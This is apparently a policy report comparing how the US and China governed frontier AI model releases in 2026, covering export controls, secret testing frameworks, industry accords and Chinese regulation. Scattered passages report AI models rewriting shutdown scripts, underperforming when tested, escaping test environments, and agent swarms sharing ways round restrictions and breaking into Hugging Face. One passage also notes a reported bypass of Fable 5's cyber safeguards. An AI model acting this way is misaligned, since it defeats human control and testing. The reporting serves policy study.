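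Why the government acted is less clear. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 perform cyber tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block. Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Reuters, cited in Kim 2026), but gave no supporting facts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without any trick.

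Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that reply, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, and the government has not publicly rebutted it. A senior White House official told Politico, however, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". If that is right, the government's letter was partly a response to Anthropic's conduct in that day's talks, and a technical rebuttal addresses only part of the reason for it.

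The government lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

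In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models, and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the earlier letter, which had already recorded a commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases". The licence requirement lasted 18 days, but these promises have no published end date and may turn out to be the more important result.

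### Whether using a model is an export

Export law is awkward to apply to a service. A company exports a chip by shipping it and a program by sending a copy. But when a customer in Berlin asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code.

One way Commerce can get around this is to use the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter used both this rule and the ordinary definition of an export, which covers sending a model abroad. Whether these rules cover the use of a model depends on whether letting someone question it counts as "releasing" it.

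The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating such access as an export would stretch the rules considerably. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. The department has also classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

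Commerce would probably reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer of technology because users can distil the model, and Anthropic's own complaints about DeepSeek and others support that argument. The *Harvard Law Review* essay draws a comparison with object code, which has never counted as a controlled release merely because it might be copied slowly and inefficiently. The comparison is weak as a description of the danger, because the US government believes Chinese companies already distil American models on an industrial scale, but it is stronger as a reading of the regulations. Commerce could rewrite the regulations to cover distillation, but it had not done so before it sent the letter.

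Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested more narrowly that a model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That could justify blocking such answers. But in his letter, Lutnick named whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

Another difficulty is the letter's scope. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he required a licence for every foreign national, so the same ban covered a Chinese intelligence officer and a German hospital. He also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had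 followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Commerce would have a stronger legal case for controlling the weights themselves. Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay both treat weights as the actual technology, so a company that gave them to a foreign employee or sent them abroad would probably be releasing or exporting technology. A Biden-era rule would have given model weights their own entry on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, giving up the simplest legal route to controlling them.

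The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the court may have little left to decide. Until a court or Congress settles the legal question, a company that receives such a letter must either obey it or take the legal risk of refusing.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was affected two weeks after Anthropic. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would release the model first to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Trump administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

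Nobody has produced a legal order requiring this delay of about 12 days. Accounts differ on who picked the early users. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, describes them as vetted by the federal government, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to widen access.

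In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) took the delay of GPT-5.6 as a sign that the policy covered the whole industry and that the government had not singled Anthropic out. Two companies in one month is little evidence of an industry-wide policy, but the second case makes it less likely that the June letter was only a product of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March.

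### What the administration has withheld

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by 1 August. Officials then briefed a handful of companies and said they would not publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

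Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the two programmes. The government agreed that month to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October it withheld everything.

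The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, but had to supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The index lists the framework as a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government is withholding it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. The last exemption is an odd one to claim for a document whose contents officials had already explained to private companies.

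The White House has a reasonable argument for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass and an attacker could learn from them what the government fears most. But that does not explain why the legal authority or the companies' duties must be secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a spokesperson conceded that some of the material is unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers at least know whether a review applies to them.

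The results are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the companies nor the administration must disclose a review's findings or even that it took place. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review only because Altman said so in September, when he called the process "productive".

### Licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress has made the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models. In an article for the Center, he conceded that no single step had created a licensing system but argued that the steps together had. His later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), lists what outsiders still cannot learn about the framework, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.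 These open questions weaken his claim a little, because it is hard to show that companies need a licence when outsiders don't know what companies must submit or what happens if they refuse.

People with very different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as an involuntary preapproval system from the start and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

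Just Security argues that a mandatory permit needs a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one without it. This is probably right about a formal permit, but it is less reassuring to a company about to launch a product. A few months in court can cost the company more than a two-week wait, and the same government buys its services and controls its exports. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June letter but complied the same evening.

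Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal unless an authority permits it. By that definition, Anthropic needed a licence between 12 and 30 June, but only for foreign users. OpenAI had no such legal duty for GPT-5.6, but it acted as if it did and waited for approval. Astra is the first known case under the finished framework. OpenAI submitted the model and began releasing it in early September, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials set conditions.

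"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of the government's influence over releases in June and early July, but "discretionary veto" better fits the public evidence from the months since. Companies can release a model unless the government objects, and officials can object at any time without having to publish their reasons. This is in some ways worse for companies than a licence, because a licence applicant can read the standard, meet it and appeal against a refusal.

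The vagueness also gives officials leverage for purposes other than safety. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what models may output. Conner imagines officials choosing one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Neither source shows that this has happened.

RANE argues that restrictions slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. The delays so far have been short compared with the American lead of six to nine months. The harm to trust may last longer, since foreign customers have learned that Washington can cut off their access in an evening.

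Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power over releases. Anthropic wrote in its protest against the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm before any emergency order, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless the government brings new evidence. Under its proposal, CAISI would do the safety reviews, and the export-control office could act only on CAISI's written findings. The article also notes that any such design gives a company a reason to reveal less to its testers if what it reveals can trigger a ban.

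### The Accord of 29 September

The administration's next step relied on the companies' own controls. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments with no legal force, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company, and OpenAI's president. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

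The signatories promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
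- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company repairs what they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. For now, each can use its own tests and hire its own auditor, because the Accord doesn't require a single method or a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

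On 3 December the White House announced that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is less firm, as companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

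All of these terms concern monitoring and oversight. None of the published terms sets a hold period, gives the government access to a model before release, limits who may use it, or lets an auditor stop a launch. A bad audit could still delay a release if the board chose to require repairs first. However, the promised controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they cover unreleased models, which the June framework treats mainly as candidates for release.

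Firmer rules could still follow. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes considering whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. The task force's report is due after 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

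### California and New York

The firmest written requirements for AI developers in the United States come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it. They do not have to wait for the state to respond before releasing the model.

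The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The amendments replaced the ban with duties to publish a safety framework and to disclose information when releasing a model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither California nor New York can refuse or delay a release under these laws, but each can fine a company that breaks its disclosure rules. The laws are therefore a weaker restraint on releases than the June letter, but much more predictable.

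The Trump administration has been trying to displace state AI laws since before the June order. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly disclosure laws, so such a standard would threaten them more directly than the loss of broadband money.

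An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* noted at the time that a national policy would need Congress and that developers remained subject to state law in the meantime. In 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that would pre-empt state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* still listed it as a proposal in July. The June order left out pre-emption, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observe. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI, Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law. That law deals with algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury, and a ruling on it would not necessarily affect rules about catastrophic risk. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, companies will have to follow California's law and, from January, New York's, whatever they agree with Washington.

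## China's rules for releasing its own models

China has had a binding national rule for launching AI products since 2023, three years before the American order of June 2026. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces them. The Measures regulate services rather than models, and most of the work of complying with them concerns what a chatbot may say about politics and society.

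### Filing before a public launch

Before launch, a company may have to complete a security assessment and file its service with the regulator. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the rules also govern how the company handles and labels its training data, and that officials can inspect the data and the algorithms. After launch, the company must moderate content, protect users and label the AI's output.

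The company runs most of the tests itself and submits the results. It also gives CAC officials accounts and API access so they can query the model, but it has not usually had to hand over the weights. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI regulation, described this procedure in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* in July 2026.

In 2023 this process was in effect a licensing system. Companies held models back for three to six months while officials finished the regulation and worked through the first approvals. Sheehan considers the process closer to registration now because officials rarely refuse outright, although the tests still take a company's staff many hours.

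Sheehan says the overwhelming majority of that time goes to political and social content. In 2025, local regulators likewise punished companies mostly for harmful content and for failing to file, according to *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, Mondaq's review of Chinese AI regulation that year. In June, for example, Shanghai officials summoned the makers of a role-play app because its characters had produced vulgar text.

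A model could therefore pass every required test and still be very good at breaking into computers. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 did not change this. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes the amendment as mainly a policy signal, with no new binding duties for developers and nothing directly on the use of AI for cyberattacks. But the CAC can add requirements through enforcement. In July 2026 it made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code, and Sheehan expects it to add cyber tests to the existing procedure.

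China's deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than the 15 days that California allows. Under a 2025 regulation, most network operators must report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not disclose them to the public. Z.ai kept a public ledger of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later took it down and said that future findings would appear in state databases.

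### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Chinese officials address dangerous abilities mainly in guidance. The main example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, a national standards committee, wrote under the CAC's direction. The first version, from 2024, treated loss of control, with AI copying itself and seeking power, as a future possibility, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

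The third version, published on 14 September 2026, describes behavior already reported in AI models. Some rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to get a better score. This description fits the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee or control.

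TC260 warns that an attacker can now direct a complex cyberattack in ordinary language. It criticises open weights for their familiar weaknesses, and closed models because outsiders can't readily audit their safeguards.

An American reader would recognise most of these risks, but the framework also lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, notes that it also covers illegal content that threatens the state's ideological security.

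The framework recommends that developers check safety both during and after training. Its most detailed advice concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk actions, and operators should revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it. The framework also includes a five-grade risk scale so that precautions can increase with the danger.

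The framework is neither a law nor a mandatory standard, so it doesn't bind companies, and it sets no deadline. Zhao adds that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to follow a model's training. It may still influence companies in practice. Wen Yuheng, a law professor who discussed it on state television, called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, in an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026) reports that the CAC consults the framework when handling security assessments and filings. If so, a company that ignores the guidance could slow its filing, at least for a service inside China.

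Part of the guidance may also become law. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the newspaper that the national standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

### Open weights and services abroad

The filing duty applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Zhao doubts that publishing a model's weights clearly counts as providing such a service. A service open only to customers abroad would fall outside the Measures, since the mainland public cannot use it.

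Many Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China and have to file it. But the filing covers the chatbot with the company's filters, which are not included in the downloaded weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by Concordia AI in late November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them.

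Until recently, companies did little to fill this gap themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December under which it now decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish the weights. Staff compare each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

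- If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, the normal procedure applies.
- If it matches the best open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its guardrails, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee.
- If it matches the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can publish the weights only after an internal analysis documents a safety margin below its red lines.

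DeepSeek's policy is stricter about open weights than anything in the binding Chinese rules. But the threshold for its lowest tier rises each time Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a stronger model, which lets DeepSeek publish more capable weights without extra checks. The red lines depend largely on expert judgement, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses. DeepSeek could also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did with its own.

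### From closed meetings to draft export controls

The government has approached open weights mainly through export law. In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, some not yet released. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people. Two of them said the limits could apply to both closed and open models. One said officials had also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

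Reuters could not learn how the limits would work, but it pointed to a May roundtable where Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, the most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or not be released at all.

On 16 July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China (2026). On 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

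Xi's two aims are compatible if Beijing encourages most open releases but keeps some power over the strongest models. The commerce and science ministries proposed roughly this approach on 16 October. Their proposal, Announcement 48, would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a large model's weights, source code and other core technology would need a licence if the model crosses any of three thresholds. The first is 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it, and the largest were at about a fifth of it. The second is two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models exceed. The third is a place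 in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The draft does not specify who would do the ranking, so this threshold could cover almost any prominent model.

The exceptions to the proposed controls matter more than the thresholds. According to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), foreign customers could keep using even a restricted model through an app, website or API. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but it could be licensed automatically if the servers belong to the Chinese provider. Companies that open-source their technology would also get automatic licences, and technology that is already public would not need one.

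Beijing proposes to regulate the transfer of the technology but not its use, which is almost the reverse of Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter in June. The proposal would not address attacks by people abroad who use a Chinese model online.

The draft is strictest about hacking. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of certain AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence. A general-purpose model with Mythos Preview's skills can do both, so it might need a licence or be banned.

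These controls are still only a proposal. The consultation closed on 15 November, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described them as proposed amendments on 3 December. Since 16 October, exporters have had a temporary duty to register such exports in advance. This duty extends to licensing a model's weights to users abroad, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains.

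DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also assured AI companies that they could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

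The draft rule is much milder than the possible limits on foreign access reported in July. But companies would still need a licence, and the ministry could stop granting licences automatically. Officials would also learn from registrations which companies plan to send what abroad. In the short run, the draft may speed up open releases, because a large model published before the final rule takes effect stays outside the controls.

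Some companies have become more careful anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The proposed ban can't be the whole explanation, since Z.ai had already reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers can't download.

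### Would Beijing hold back a Chinese Mythos?

Sheehan expects Beijing to restrict a Chinese model that can hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview, at least for a time. If the jump in ability is sudden, he thinks the government would first use the model to repair its own systems and critical infrastructure, then let selected companies use it, then allow a wider release and eventually open weights. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. This gives Sheehan's view some support, because an open-weight Chinese model with the same skills would be at least as dangerous.

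Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects less disruption. He argued on the same podcast that a model able to find and exploit flaws is equally able to repair them, and that China's existing system can handle the problem without the upheaval seen in Washington. He still expects a delay while banks, regulated industries and operators of public infrastructure make repairs. The two men differ mainly over how far a delay would depart from normal practice.

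Beijing has a strong reason not to let a delay become permanent. On the Trivium China Podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium describes open weights as a geopolitical position for China. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change the government's mind, and that the government would then be more likely to close access than to share what had happened.

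As written, the filing rules let a company publish a model that has passed the content tests even if it has had no cyber test, so a dangerous model could be released by accident. Sheehan doubts that a company would take that risk with a model this dangerous, and Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have been cautious since then, which makes his view more convincing. A delay of a few months therefore seems more likely than an immediate open release or a permanent ban. But a delay might not protect other countries, because Chinese banks could fix the flaws before foreign banks had heard of them.

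In July a co-founder of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of 2026. The American think tank IAPS estimated February 2027. Adding the general lag of six to nine months to the April announcement of Mythos Preview gives a date between October 2026 and January 2027. The longer lag found on private tests extends the range to February.

There is less evidence on hacking itself. GLM-5.3 found enough flaws for Z.ai to keep a ledger of them, and Kimi K3 escaped a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute in August. Neither result measures how a Chinese model compares with Mythos Preview at building working exploits. The winter of 2026–27 remains a reasonable forecast for such a model, but companies now remove offensive skills before release, so a Chinese developer could have one internally for months before outsiders learned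 of it.

### Chinese and US rules side by side

China has clear legal authority over public AI services, and its regulator already sees them before launch, but the tests it requires largely leave out hacking. The US government has a cyber test but no statute requiring companies to take it. Each country would find it easier to copy the part it lacks than to accept the other's whole system. China would need to add a test to an existing procedure, while the United States would probably need Congress to act.

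| Part of the rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative AI services for the mainland public, whatever their ability; open weights probably fall outside. Draft export rules would add large or top-ranked models | Models that a classified cyber test identifies, if the company takes part; state laws use computing power |
| Tests | Mostly political and social content; officials can also inspect training data and algorithms | Cyber ability in the federal test; companies choose their own wider tests |
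| Decision | The CAC for public services; the Commerce Ministry for technology exports | The company, though federal officials can object |
| Time | Delays of three to six months in 2023; now closer to registration | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model |
| Users | Foreigners can use models online; the draft would require licences to install the largest ones abroad | Trusted partners may come first; in June 2026 Commerce barred foreign nationals from two models |
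| Later duties | Content control, labelling and fast incident reports to the authorities | Incident reports under state law; voluntary outside audits under the September Accord |

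## Why China would want a say in American release rules

American release rules don't bind Chinese companies, but they help determine who first gets a model that can break into Chinese computers. They also affect whether Chinese firms can use the best models and how long their American competitors must wait before selling a new one. Beijing could therefore want a say for any of five reasons: to protect itself from attacks, get access to the models, influence safety standards, slow the American industry, or learn what American models can do. The evidence for these motives is uneven, and very little of it comes from officials speaking on the record.

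### What Beijing has said

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw Anthropic's Mythos and similar American models as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. The report, which The Business Times carried as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. China's Foreign Ministry referred Bloomberg's questions to other authorities, and the Commerce Ministry did not reply.

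This is reasonable evidence of what some officials think but weak evidence of a policy. The sources may have wanted to influence the talks expected in September, and readers cannot tell how senior the worried officials are. The evidence for the fear of attack is stronger, because State Security Minister Chen Yixin expressed it under his own name the following month. No minister has publicly backed the complaint about access in the same way.

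The other main piece of evidence is a post of 30 August by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post set two conditions. Before any "substantive" talks, the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and all participants must jointly draw the line between real security threats and mere technological competition.

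Yuyuan Tantian (2026), which the newsletter Sinocism republished in Chinese with a translation, opens with a long attack on Anthropic. The writers recall that China's industry ministry had warned that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. They ask how Anthropic became a synonym for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony" (越界、监控与霸权).

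Bloomberg notes that the account often signals official policy thinking. A post like this lets the government try out a position it can later drop. The conditions look more like an opening bid than fixed requirements, since Beijing seems to have treated the first one flexibly. Three weeks after the post, Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York, although Washington was still keeping its testing framework secret.

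No Chinese ministry is known to have asked Washington directly to change when American companies release models or who gets them. The closest thing to a Chinese position on release is Yuyuan Tantian's proposal in late July for a tiered system, in which access to future models would depend on their power and potential risks. The closest thing to a request came in the spring, when a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and the company refused on the spot, according to a New York Times report summarised in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. It is unclear whether the Chinese government had sent the representative.

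### Protection from attacks

China and the United States use many of the same browsers and operating systems, so a model that finds a flaw in them also finds a way into Chinese systems. A release rule can determine who gets the model first and how long they have to fix flaws before others get access. In April Anthropic gave this head start to its partners in Project Glasswing. Chinese users of Firefox or Linux benefit once the maintainers publish a fix, but few of the partners had any reason to examine software used mainly by Chinese banks and utilities.

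Beijing could want more time for repairs, early warning of serious flaws, or proof that a model's safeguards work before its general release. It has reason to worry about accidents as well as deliberate attacks. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki in the spring and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. Nearly 700 agents later worked together in a break-in at Hugging Face. No government ordered either action, and a similar one could just as easily hit a Chinese target.

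ChinaTalk suggests a less defensive reason. The Chinese government believed it was better at cyberattacks than everyone except the US National Security Agency (NSA), and it would lose much of that advantage if anyone could use a model like Mythos.

However, Chinese officials do not seem to worry mainly about criminals. Chen warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security and its critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). If crime were the main concern, Beijing could start by restricting China's own open-weight models, which its binding rules hardly limit yet. Fear of attack is probably Beijing's best-supported motive, but much of it is fear of the American state.

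### Safer from criminals, more exposed to the NSA

Any Chinese demand that the United States hold dangerous models back has a drawback for China. If an American rule keeps a model from the public but gives it to US agencies, fewer criminals can use it against China. But the agencies that spy on China still have the model, while Chinese defenders have no access to it.

Under the June executive order, the US government can get a model before the company's partners do. Khalid cites a June TechCrunch report that the NSA was preparing Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. During a hold period, the NSA could therefore look for flaws in Chinese systems with a model that nobody in China could use to find and fix them.

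American companies' other government work adds to the suspicion. *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026) points out that Claude was the first commercial language model on classified US military networks. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report, published after the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that the military had built Claude into its intelligence work and simulations. In *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* (Yang, 2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued that the US drive to integrate AI into its military could set off an arms race, and called for international red lines.

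After a public release, the NSA would still have the model, but Chinese defenders would also have a chance to use it, at least through proxies, and so would criminals. Whether Beijing gains from a longer hold depends on whether it fears the NSA or criminals more, and on what happens during the hold. If the company's partners use the time to repair widely used software, the NSA also loses some of the flaws it could have exploited. If they repair only their own systems, China gains much less.

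Asking only for longer holds would therefore make little sense for Beijing. It would do better to ask for early warning of flaws, a place for Chinese defenders among the first users, or limits on what US intelligence agencies may do with a model. A release rule could in principle include such limits, since giving a model to the NSA is a restricted release. But Washington is very unlikely to let Beijing restrict those agencies.

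### Access to the models

A Chinese bank that wanted to use Mythos to check its own software could not get it. Anthropic's ban covers Chinese-owned companies even outside China, and Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for the company, said no other frontier developer had gone that far. By contrast, the June expansion of Project Glasswing included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis by CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University.

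A government rule could make this exclusion permanent. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June enforced it for a few weeks. A rule could instead let vetted Chinese security teams apply on the same terms as German or Japanese ones. The think tank's request and the officials' complaint to Bloomberg both suggest that some people in Beijing would like this.

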